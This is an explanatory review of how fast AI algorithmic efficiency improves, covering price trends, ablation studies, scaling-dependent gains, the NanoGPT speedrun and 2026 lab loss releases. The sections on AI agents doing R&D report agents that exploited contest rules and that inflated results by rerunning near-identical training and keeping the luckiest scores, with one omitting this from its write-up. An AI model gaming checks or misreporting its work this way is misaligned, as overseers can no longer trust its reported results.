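Shah also pointed out that developers increasingly tune their models to well-known benchmarks, and that test questions leak into training data over time. The author agreed that both were important limitations and did not try to estimate their size. They disagreed more about reasoning. The author regards it as ordinary algorithmic progress, like the transformer. Shah replied that training compute used to be a good proxy for the cost of getting a result, but stops being one when models can use more compute on each answer. The author's view seems right for judging how soon a small developer can train a capable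 model, and Shah's for judging how soon that developer can afford to use it widely.

Whether to count distilled models also depends on the purpose of the estimate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves them out of its main analysis because the compute for their final training run does not include what was used to train the teacher model. The researcher who made the 60x estimate calls this exclusion unprincipled for measuring catch-up progress, since developers will by default use existing models to train new ones. That is reasonable for followers with access to a stronger model's outputs, but if its developer restricts access, a rate that includes distilled models would overstate how fast others can catch up. Distilled models are also hard to identify in the data because companies often do not disclose whether they used distillation. Including the known ones made little difference to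 the results in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which is weak evidence that distillation is not the main cause of the measured progress.

By the end of the exchange, Shah agreed that 3x was too low for catch-up progress, and the two had fairly similar estimates. The author's overall estimate was 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x, and Shah's forecast for the same target implied about 13x.

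### From prices to efficiency

Prices give evidence about inference efficiency. The price per token is a poor guide, because newer models often use many more tokens for the same question. The token price of a given capability fell about 82x a year, according to the analysis that produced the 60x estimate. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark and found a fall of 5x to 10x a year.

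They combined Epoch AI's records of the tokens each model used with the lowest token prices listed between April 2024 and November 2025. Their largest sample, for the science test GPQA Diamond, had 138 prices for 93 models. They then fitted the formula

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · time

where the logit function stretches the ends of the scale, so that going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in price at a constant score. The main analysis keeps only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

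If reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond costs $100, this trend implies that it costs $18.80 a year later, a 5.3x fall. Some of that fall may come from sellers accepting smaller margins. Anyone with suitable chips can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. For open-weight models alone, the price falls 4.6x, to $21.70. Chips also deliver more computation per dollar each year. To remove this effect, Gundlach and colleagues divide the 4.6x by 1.43, which leaves a 3.2x efficiency gain, enough on its own to lower the cost from $100 to about $31.

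| Yearly fall in price at a constant score | GPQA Diamond | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3x | 11.7x |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6x | 4.7x |
| Open-weight models, hardware removed | 3.2x | 3.3x |

The two benchmarks agree closely in the last row, but the 90% interval for GPQA Diamond is 1.5x to 6.8x. The adjustments are also rough. The divisor of 1.43 is based on the assumption that hardware costs fall by 30% a year, but the cited source reports a 30% improvement in performance per dollar, which would make the divisor 1.3 and the efficiency gain 3.5x. The gap between open and closed models might reflect faster technical progress at closed laboratories as well as shrinking margins. How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones matters less here, because a constant lag would not change the rate.

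The choice of models is a larger concern. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, the GPQA Diamond price fell only 1.2x a year, and after the hardware adjustment there was no measurable efficiency gain. They suggest that developers of the other models were aiming for speed or for abilities the benchmark does not test. The 3x figure therefore describes only the models with the lowest prices for their scores on one test. For all models, the rate also varied with performance, with prices falling 31x a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7x in the lowest.

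Although a fixed level of performance has become cheaper, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the most capable models on these benchmarks rose by 3x to 18x a year. On GPQA Diamond, holding the price constant roughly halved the rate of improvement among the best-value models, but made no difference among the seven models that set new records for accuracy. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, attributes less of the progress to spending. It found that the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubled about every three months under both strict and loose cost limits, although the systems may have succeeded mainly on the cheaper tasks of each length.

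### Epoch AI's 13-fold figure

In *The plunging price of thought*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. He found that this cost had fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, which compounds to about a 13-fold fall each year.

An o3 model that OpenAI released in January 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts the fall at roughly 725-fold. That is almost 100x a year, which is unusually steep. At the average rate, the price would have fallen about 40-fold over the same period.

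The price decline also slowed, which the average does not show. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor*, a Turkish news report on the study, says prices fell 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later, or about 75x and 5x a year. On some tests the price fell steadily, while on others it stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Roodman and Bye apply the 13x rate to the past five years, but Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that Epoch AI tracked prices only from 2023 and extrapolated the earlier part.

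The 13x figure includes the effects of margins and hardware, so it is not an efficiency estimate. The adjustments from *The Price of Progress* would reduce it to about 8x using the GPQA Diamond figures and to just under 4x using the mathematics figures. This conversion is rough because the two studies cover different periods and tests, but it brings their results much closer together.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that distillation explains most of the 3x gain in inference. As the largest models improve, the small models trained on their outputs improve too, and reach scores that once required a large model. If so, prices would fall more slowly without further progress in the largest models.

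For comparison, the post gives the example of training GPT-2, which cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. Seven years later, nanochat, a small open project, matched it for $73. The author guesses that this 600-fold saving breaks down into 6x from cheaper hardware, 8x from better data, 5x from better learning algorithms and 2.5x from engineering. Excluding hardware, the gain is about 100x in seven years, or 1.9x a year.

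### Did progress speed up with reasoning models?

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress changed around then on four measures: the ECI; an index of mathematics benchmarks; WeirdML V2, a programming index; and the time horizon from the evaluator METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, including a straight line and several that bend upward, and checked how well each predicted the following six months. They then added the next model and repeated the test.

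On three measures, fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well, so the evidence that progress sped up is much stronger than the evidence for any particular shape. The result held when the researchers adjusted for the growing number of releases, which can make progress look faster than it is.

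Epoch AI's September 2026 update put the ECI trend at 14 points a year for reasoning models, against 6 points a year for earlier ones. The trend line for reasoning models also began almost 5 points above the earlier line. It covers record-setting models up to June 2026 and, extended to mid-September, reaches about 166, which is the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Anthropic tracks a similar trend with AECI, its own version of the index.

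Capability can grow faster without efficiency growing faster. Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points to the index. The extra 8 points a year would then correspond to about 6x more effective compute every year. But laboratories were also spending more on reinforcement learning and letting models reason for longer, and the index does not separate the effects of those changes from the effects of better methods.

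Scores on WeirdML V2 did not accelerate, and a single straight line fit their whole history best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on such conditions. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change in the trend. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works especially well. Models may not have improved as fast on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

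## Controlled experiments on where the gains come from

Statistical studies can only compare the models that developers chose to publish, and those models usually differ in many ways at once. In an ablation, researchers instead train the same model with and without one technique and compare the compute needed to reach the same loss.

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations to find out which techniques produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for language models. They trained a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters on C4, a collection of web text. They swapped one component at a time, retuned the learning rate for each version, and measured the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version could reach.

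| Newer component | Older component | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer's main step | Normalization after it | 1.87x |
| AdamW optimiser | SGD, a simpler optimiser | 1.67x |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17x |
| RMSNorm, a simplified normalization | Standard layer normalization | 1.09x |
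| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Two other common schedules | under 1.05x |

None of the changes to normalization, position encoding or the activation function halved the compute. Normalization keeps the numbers inside the network within a stable range, position encoding represents the order of the tokens, and the activation function is a simple nonlinear step inside each layer.

Multiplying the gains from separate ablations overstates their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once to approximate a 2017 transformer, the modern version was only 1.33x more efficient, although the separate ablations predicted 3.55x. Going from an LSTM to the modern transformer improved efficiency by 7.9x instead of the predicted 21.7x. A possible reason is that removing a single component from a well-matched design can reduce efficiency by more than the component originally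 added. The combined figures are imprecise, though. The 1.33x comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes, and a comparison of individual training runs gives 2.7x.

The experiments did not cover mixture of experts, training data or tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Gundlach and colleagues use estimates from other studies for these gains, about 2x for mixture of experts, 3x for data and 1.6x for tokenizers. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9x gives about 76x for a small model, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

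Some of these borrowed figures are doubtful. Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who wrote *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks the tokenizer estimate compares good practice with the odd choice of building a tokenizer from English text and using it on many languages. A recent tokenizer compresses text only 0–15% better than GPT-2's from 2019. The figure for data, however, may be too low. One large study claims 10x for its own dataset, and Patel and Han credit data with most of the progress in pretraining, based on their experiments with successive years' recipes and datasets.

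### Two loss curves with different slopes

Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether the missing gains appear only in larger models. They trained LSTMs, modern transformers and older-style transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, which took three days on eight graphics chips. For each design they took the best loss at each level of compute and fitted a scaling law, with an irreducible loss of 1.9:

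LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

Modern transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

On logarithmic axes, the reducible loss in each formula is a straight line whose slope is the exponent. If the two lines were parallel, the horizontal gap between them would be the same everywhere, and so would the compute multiplier. The transformer's line is steeper, so the gap widens as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal shows how many times more compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer trained with C operations:

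multiplier ≈ 9.4 × 10⁻⁶ · C^0.388

Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Compute an LSTM needs | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.80 | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 15x |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.83 | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 90x |
| 10²² | 0.78 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3,200x |
| 10²⁵ | 0.41 | 5 × 10²⁹ | 47,000x |

These figures use the rounded constants above, and all but the first row lie beyond the range of the experiments. At the small scales they measured, Gundlach and colleagues found an advantage of 7.9x at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29x at 2.5. The multipliers are also smaller if the LSTM's budget is the starting point. A transformer can match the loss of an LSTM trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP using about 26 times less compute, and that of an LSTM trained with 10²⁵ FLOP using about 2,300 times less.

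The measured rate of progress depends on the size of the training runs. A university group that always trains with 10¹⁸ FLOP gets a one-time 90x efficiency gain from switching to transformers. If a company makes the same switch and then increases its runs from 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP, its efficiency multiplier rises another 36-fold without any new invention. An analyst who plotted the company's multiplier by year would see a steady exponential. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the innovations they consider might together give only 20x, less than the 32x that Moore's law gives over ten years.

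Most other changes did not show this pattern. The older-style transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093, and switching the optimiser from SGD to AdamW hardly affected the slope. Earlier work had mostly found that a new architecture or optimiser shifts the scaling curve without changing its slope, although one study on speech data also found steeper scaling for transformers than for LSTMs.

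### Rebuilding the historical total

The other scale-dependent gain came from correcting how developers divided compute between model size and training data. The Kaplan scaling law of 2020 recommended spending most of any extra compute on a bigger model, with parameters growing in proportion to C^0.73 and training tokens to C^0.27, where C is training compute. The Chinchilla law of 2022 recommended increasing both about equally. The two laws recommend nearly the same split around 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP but diverge in larger runs. Under a formula derived by Gundlach and colleagues, the gain from the correction is 1.2x at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7x at 1.3 × 10²² and 18x at 10²⁴.

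That calculation assumes developers followed the 2020 rule exactly, but Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many models nobody knows which rule the developers used. Ho and colleagues calculated a much lower figure for PaLM, 1.6x, so the estimate seems to depend heavily on assumptions about earlier practice.

For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues set the compute of a notable model at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and combine three multipliers:

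352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla correction) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

The 2.6x is roughly the product of the gains from modern components (1.33x) and mixture of experts (2x). Because the gains multiply, shares of the total only make sense on a logarithmic scale, where the transformer accounts for 72%, the Chinchilla correction for 16% and everything else for 12%. If this is right, architecture improved in rare jumps separated by long periods of small refinements.

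The size of the total gain is far less certain than the finding that most of it came from the two scale-dependent changes. The largest transformer in the experiments used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure requires extrapolating by a factor of about 65,000. Gundlach and colleagues tested how the total changes if the difference between the two exponents is 25% larger or smaller. It ranged from 485x to 35,860x when they kept the curves fixed to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and from 17x to 2,160,000x when they changed the exponent alone, which also shifts the curve within the measured range. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in both cases.

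An unfairly weak LSTM would also exaggerate the transformer's advantage. To guard against this, Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate of each design separately and found that one layer worked better than two. They also removed dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, and this lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. But researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers well, and almost nobody has done the same for LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap.

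Scale dependence also makes good ideas hard to recognise, because a technique that helps only in large runs may look mediocre, or even harmful, in the small experiments that researchers use to choose between ideas. The same dependence affects whether AI could speed up its own development without more chips.

### Do similar rates describe the same progress?

Byrnes draws on these experiments to argue that headline rates of 3x or 4x a year combine gains that behave very differently. Byrnes estimates that better learning algorithms, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, raised training efficiency by less than 10x between 2018 and early 2026, or about 30% a year. This guess includes 3x for mixture of experts, less than 1.5x for the small components and tokenizers, and 2x for techniques that Gundlach and colleagues did not study.

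Engineering improvements take constant work, but their gains are limited because no chip can run above its peak speed and no number format can use less than one bit. Better data raises benchmark scores, probably by a lot, but does little to improve perplexity on a fixed text. Byrnes considers methods for handling long passages very important but has no figure for their effect. Reinforcement learning and image processing add capabilities that an efficiency multiplier describes poorly.

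On this view, the 8-month halving time found by Ho and colleagues is mostly a product of growing scale. One commenter doubted this because the dataset includes models trained with similar compute in different years, and the formula should show no progress if the later ones were no better. But date and compute are strongly correlated, which makes that check unreliable. According to Byrnes, Anson Ho has since agreed with the main point about scale dependence but questioned whether such small experiments could detect every benefit.

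Byrnes is equally sceptical of Dario Amodei's guess of 4x a year, which would compound to about 16,000x over seven years. Byrnes suspects that Amodei is counting some hardware gains twice, for example when engineers adapt a training method to a new chip that is faster with low-precision numbers.

Commenters objected that Amodei was describing the current rate, not a seven-year average. His own text supports this reading, since he cites a 2020 estimate of 1.68x a year and says progress has probably sped up significantly since. A rate that rose steadily from 1.68x to 4x over seven years would compound to only about 800x. Byrnes replied that progress should have been easier in 2020, when more simple improvements remained. But the number of researchers has grown greatly since then, so his reply does little to answer the objection.

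The most damaging objection concerns techniques that the experiments left out. A commenter listed more than a dozen from DeepSeek's models and Kimi K2, another Chinese model, and put the gain from one of them, the Muon optimiser, at about 2x. One of the paper's authors replied that the study deliberately covers only 2012 to mid-2023. The study therefore cannot support a low estimate for the years since. After the discussion, Byrnes raised the estimate for learning algorithms from 3–5x to 10x.

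The same commenter gave evidence for Byrnes's view of engineering. Large training runs ran at 30% of their chips' peak speed in 2019, 46% in 2022, and between 38% and 55% in 2024. Engineers have mostly been offsetting the communication delays of growing clusters.

In another disputed case, Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on a common-sense benchmark using about a tenth of their compute. The commenter took this as evidence of large gains beyond distillation and synthetic data. Byrnes pointed out that Gopher's training collection contained 2.1 terabytes of books, while the other models' collection contained about 0.1 terabytes. Separating the two explanations would require an experiment that trains the same model on both collections.

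### The NanoGPT speedrun

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun offers a long series of such comparisons. Contestants train a small language model on a fixed dataset, using eight Nvidia H100 chips, until its loss falls to 3.28. They may change the architecture, the optimiser and the code, and the fastest run sets the record. The starting point in May 2024 was a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that took about 45 minutes to train. By April 2026, after 82 records, the record time was under two minutes.

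Much of that progress came from catching up with known methods. METR classified the first 77 records, which together made training 31x faster. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed 6.7x, adaptations of existing work 3.0x, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6x. Only one of the first 20 records was an original invention, compared with a third of the later ones. Between record 19, in January 2025, and record 82, training time fell by 57%, a speedup of roughly 2x a year, and no single step contributed more than 8%.

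The contest measures time, which can fall without any reduction in the number of operations. Contestants gained 9% in 2024 just by installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software they used to build the model. Muon, an optimizer that came out of the contest, instead reduced the amount of training needed to reach the target, which cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes.

Parker Whitfill estimates that the time needed to match the original GPT-2 on the same hardware has fallen 707-fold since 2019. Hans Gundlach estimates that the cost has fallen about 75-fold. Both find that the number of operations fell by only 1.6x to 1.7x a year, or 27x to 41x over seven years. Whitfill's figures therefore imply a further 17x to 26x from faster execution. The contest gives little support to the idea that the operations needed for a fixed loss fall 3x a year, at least for a model this small and with the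 dataset held fixed.

Some of the inventions carry over to large models. Muon, for example, was adopted for Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two much larger Chinese models. Some records, however, depend on details of the contest, such as the exact loss target or the eight-chip machine. Large runs also have problems that the contest doesn't test, including communication between thousands of chips. The scaling experiments suggest that a 2% gain in the contest could be much larger at scale, or disappear.

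### AI agents as inventors of efficiency gains

METR used the speedrun to test whether AI agents can find such improvements themselves. It measured the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the researchers for the same money only when the budget is below that level.

The calculation requires an estimate of what human progress costs. Two leading contestants estimated that six of their records, a combined 9.8% improvement, had taken them about 140 hours. METR combined this with estimates by a language model that examined the code, and settled on about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. This cost had stayed surprisingly stable as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. It excludes the work behind published papers and much of the time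 contestants spent thinking.

METR started six models from record 78 and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days on its own operation and on experiments. The apparent gains from earlier models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came from random variation between runs and disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, making training about 1.5% faster, with an expenditure horizon of $3,300. GPT-5.5 gained about 1%, with a horizon of $2,300.

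The horizon is very sensitive to the human price. Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120 if a 1% improvement costs people $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if it costs $10,000. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the agents, because their costs included computing time while the human price covered only labour. Experiments made up 70–90% of most agents' costs, and METR thinks its setup wasted much of that money. But cheaper experiments would not have helped much, because the agents' progress slowed sharply after the early gains.

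The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the agents' ideas good enough to adopt, but these accounted for only 50–60% of the speedup. The maintainer's favorite was GPT-5.5's improvement to the code that feeds data to the chips. GPT-5.5 also tried about 650 variants, mostly small changes to settings. Some changes exploited the rules, for example by freezing part of the network just before the loss reached its target. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities relevant to AI R&D are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

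*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models can invent a new training method, which is harder than tuning an existing program. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of chip time, without internet access, to develop a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing method. The benchmark for success was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique humans had recently invented in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

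On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, apparently by copying older methods. But its technique slowed training considerably, and at equal training time it achieved 15%. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's percentages refer to gains in test scores, so they can't be converted into compute multipliers. The experiment also used a single target invention, which is a small sample.

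Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the luckiest scores. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol did not mention them in its write-up. A laboratory that used such agents would need researchers to check every claimed gain.

GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the highest score by partially copying the method, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that implementing ideas remains a bottleneck, as does coming up with them.

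Both tests have a clear numerical score. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that such evaluations cover only narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify. It gives early evidence from two case studies that agents cannot yet do more open-ended research.

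## Loss figures that laboratories released in late 2026

Experiments on small models give little direct information about the largest training runs, and the companies behind those runs have rarely published their losses. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI released the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5. On December 4, Anthropic released a loss curve going back to Claude 1, from 2023. Both releases are part of a debate about slowing AI development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on loss, and to cross each one only after they get better at understanding and monitoring their models.

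### OpenAI's series and the break in 2026

OpenAI scores its base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained, on a held-out sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent OpenAI models below 0.8. At a loss of 0.99, the probability a model gives the correct next token is about 37%, as a geometric mean over all tokens. That probability rises to 40% at a loss of 0.91 and 47% at 0.76.

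Pachocki associates these small differences in loss with large changes in ability. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, which began to produce "groundbreaking results". He expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, accepts this account of the mathematics but doubts it shows that the lower loss caused the results, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time.

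METR published an analysis two days after OpenAI's release, in which Cotra and Denain plotted the losses against the models' release dates and fitted two connected straight lines. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit. The fitted loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A scaling law would lead one to expect the decline to slow instead.

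The losses behind the straight first line fell unevenly. Loss dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and then hardly changed for almost three years. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 both scored about 0.904 and o3 scored 0.902, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply to OpenAI. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025, which scored 0.876. Mowshowitz reads the graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and steady improvement again only from GPT-5.3. Even GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5.

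The size of the acceleration therefore depends on which models are compared. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the best loss fell by about 0.017 a year. From GPT-4.5 to the model at 0.76, it fell by at least 0.067 a year, about four times as fast rather than seven. A single line from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76 would fall by roughly 0.05 a year, and the long plateau is as unusual relative to that line as the steep fall that ended it.

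### What the fall implies about effective compute

With a scaling exponent a and an irreducible loss E, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 implies that effective compute grew by a factor of

((0.91 − E) / (0.76 − E))^(1/a)

Suppose the exponent is 0.05. If E is 0.3, the reducible loss fell from 0.61 to 0.46, and effective compute must have grown by (0.61/0.46)²⁰, or about 280x. If E is 0.5, the reducible loss fell from 0.41 to 0.26, and the same calculation gives about 9,000x.

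| Irreducible loss | Exponent 0.05 | Exponent 0.093 | Exponent 0.154 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37x | 7x | 3x |
| 0.3 | 280x | 21x | 6x |
| 0.5 | 9,000x | 130x | 19x |
| 0.6 | 560,000x | 1,200x | 73x |

Gundlach and colleagues measured or cited the two larger exponents for other text, and neither necessarily applies to OpenAI's code. The irreducible loss is also unknown, so the published losses are compatible with anything from a modest increase in effective compute to an enormous one.

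GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so growth of 280x by November 2026 would average about 4.6x a year, and growth of 9,000x about 12x a year. These rates include growth in physical compute. If OpenAI's pretraining runs grew 100-fold over the period, better methods and data would account for 2.8x in the first case and 90x in the second. If the runs grew tenfold, the figures would be 28x and 900x. Nobody can attribute any of the fall in loss to algorithms without knowing how much compute each model used.

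The same arithmetic gives a reason not to extend METR's second line. Another year at 0.156 would take the loss from 0.76 to about 0.60. With an exponent of 0.05, that would require a 4,000-fold increase in effective compute if E is 0.3, and a 90-million-fold increase if E is 0.5. The second line also covers only about nine months, so it describes a single burst of progress and gives little basis for a long forecast.

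OpenAI's methods could have improved despite the plateau, because a developer can use better methods to reduce the compute a model needs instead of lowering its loss. With an exponent of 0.05, GPT-4o's loss corresponds to 1.2 to 1.3 times GPT-4's effective compute, depending on which of the two values of E is used. If GPT-4o had needed a tenth of GPT-4's physical compute, its methods would have been at least 12 times as efficient as GPT-4's, and the loss curve would look the same.

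Some evidence suggests that developers were making this choice. *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, published by Understanding AI in December 2024, describes a year in which the leading laboratories released surprisingly strong small models but no dramatically better large ones. Google said its mid-sized Gemini 1.5 Pro performed about as well as its earlier top model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Anthropic said its mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the larger Claude 3 Opus on several benchmarks. These comparisons are between finished products, so post-training may explain part of the gain.

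Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes OpenAI's release as rare evidence from a closed laboratory that pretraining is still improving, but would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as the earlier ones in such a plot, OpenAI got its lower losses by using more compute, and if they lie below it, the methods or the data improved. To measure that improvement, OpenAI would also have to train an old recipe at several sizes and score the resulting models on the same code.

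### More compute, stored research or help from AI?

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, argues that public information explains most of the break. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. It then solved the problem with a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. OpenAI could then have trained larger models in quick succession on chips it already had. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have been long enough, since outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months.

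gw does not claim that this account is definitely right, but considers it the null hypothesis and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out of its analysis. OpenAI's own explanation is close to it. In a footnote, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investments in compute. It does not divide the credit between the two.

Press reports from the time also suggest that scaling had stalled. Understanding AI cites reports by Bloomberg and The Information that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all disappointed with recent large training runs. OpenAI had intended Orion to succeed GPT-4, but it improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The research firm SemiAnalysis disputed this interpretation, reporting that Anthropic had successfully trained Claude 3.5 Opus and, instead of releasing it, used it to generate training data and feedback for a smaller model.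 The loss series fits the reports of a stall at least for OpenAI, since GPT-4.5 was its only model before 2026 to improve much on GPT-4.

The scaling law gives a rough test of whether stored-up research and a surge of compute could explain the drop in loss. Going from GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 to 0.76, with an exponent of 0.05, takes about 230 times the effective compute if E is 0.3. Two years of better methods at 3x a year would supply 9x of that, leaving about 26x for larger training runs. That seems plausible for a company that had not scaled up for two years and was still buying chips. If E is 0.5, the total is about 6,700x and the remainder about 750x, which is much harder to explain by larger runs alone. With an exponent of 0.093, the total is only about 19x if E is 0.3 and 110x if E is 0.5, and research and compute could easily account for either.

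The distinction between stored research and extra physical compute matters for an efficiency estimate because only the research is algorithmic progress. Research that OpenAI completed in 2024 and first used in a large model in 2026 counts as progress, but it appears in the loss curve two years late. An analyst who treated the steep part of the curve as the current pace of research would overestimate that pace, just as an analyst in 2025 would have underestimated it from the plateau. Either stored research or extra compute would produce a burst of improvement that fades once the unused ideas or idle chips run out.

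AI systems might also have sped up the research, in which case the faster pace could last. OpenAI credits automation with a smaller part of the acceleration, but says AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. The timing also suggests that AI was not the main cause. If OpenAI's models became very good at mathematical research at a loss of about 0.76, they did so after most of the fall in loss had taken place. Weaker models could still have helped by writing code and running experiments.

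Pachocki thinks a much larger effect is conceivable as soon as 2027. He draws an analogy with mathematics, where results came one after another once the model was good enough. Deep learning researchers have often missed simple insights for years, so a capable model might find many of them quickly. He acknowledges that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does. Epoch AI's test of GPT-5.6 Sol is another reason for caution, because the model fell far short of a recent human invention.

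### Could the test itself exaggerate the break?

Mowshowitz mentions a concern about tokenizers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one called cl100k, and OpenAI switched to o200k with GPT-4o. Because o200k has a larger vocabulary, it tends to divide the same text into fewer tokens, each of which contains more information and is harder to predict. If o200k needed 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, a loss of 0.904 per new token would equal about 0.859 per old token.

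A tokenizer change of this kind would hide progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the plateau look flatter than it was. It would not create the steep fall in 2026, because the models on both sides of February 2026 came after the switch. A second tokenizer change could affect the fall, but a larger vocabulary would again raise the loss per token, so it would not explain the fall.

The held-out sample is also small, as OpenAI admits. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is a measurement artifact, which Mowshowitz considers possible but unlikely. A small sample can easily give the wrong average loss for all the company's code. But a sample that is unusually easy or hard is so for every model, and much of the error cancels out in the difference between two models' losses. The sample would produce a false break only if it contained text that became especially easy for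 the models of 2026.

Training data could have that effect, because developers have been putting more emphasis on code, and newer models may predict code better without having improved as much on other text. OpenAI similarly acknowledges that how well its older models GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities, given what they trained on. Raschka expects some future pretraining gains to come from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to include in the training mix.

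Patel and Han avoided using loss on a fixed text for this reason. They attribute a 12.0x efficiency gain to better data and 3.7x to better model recipes between 2019 and 2025, at a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP. If data matters anywhere near as much in OpenAI's training runs, a better data mix could account for a good part of the 2026 fall in loss. Some of that fall would reflect general improvement, and some would only reflect training text that more closely resembles the test text.

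Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, offers some evidence that the choice of text does not matter much. He measured the losses of 19 open-weight base models on three datasets each of web text, code and miscellaneous text. All the text was newer than the models' training data, and he adjusted the losses for differences between tokenizers. Models that did well on one kind of text generally did well on the others, and using code instead of web text hardly changed his main result.

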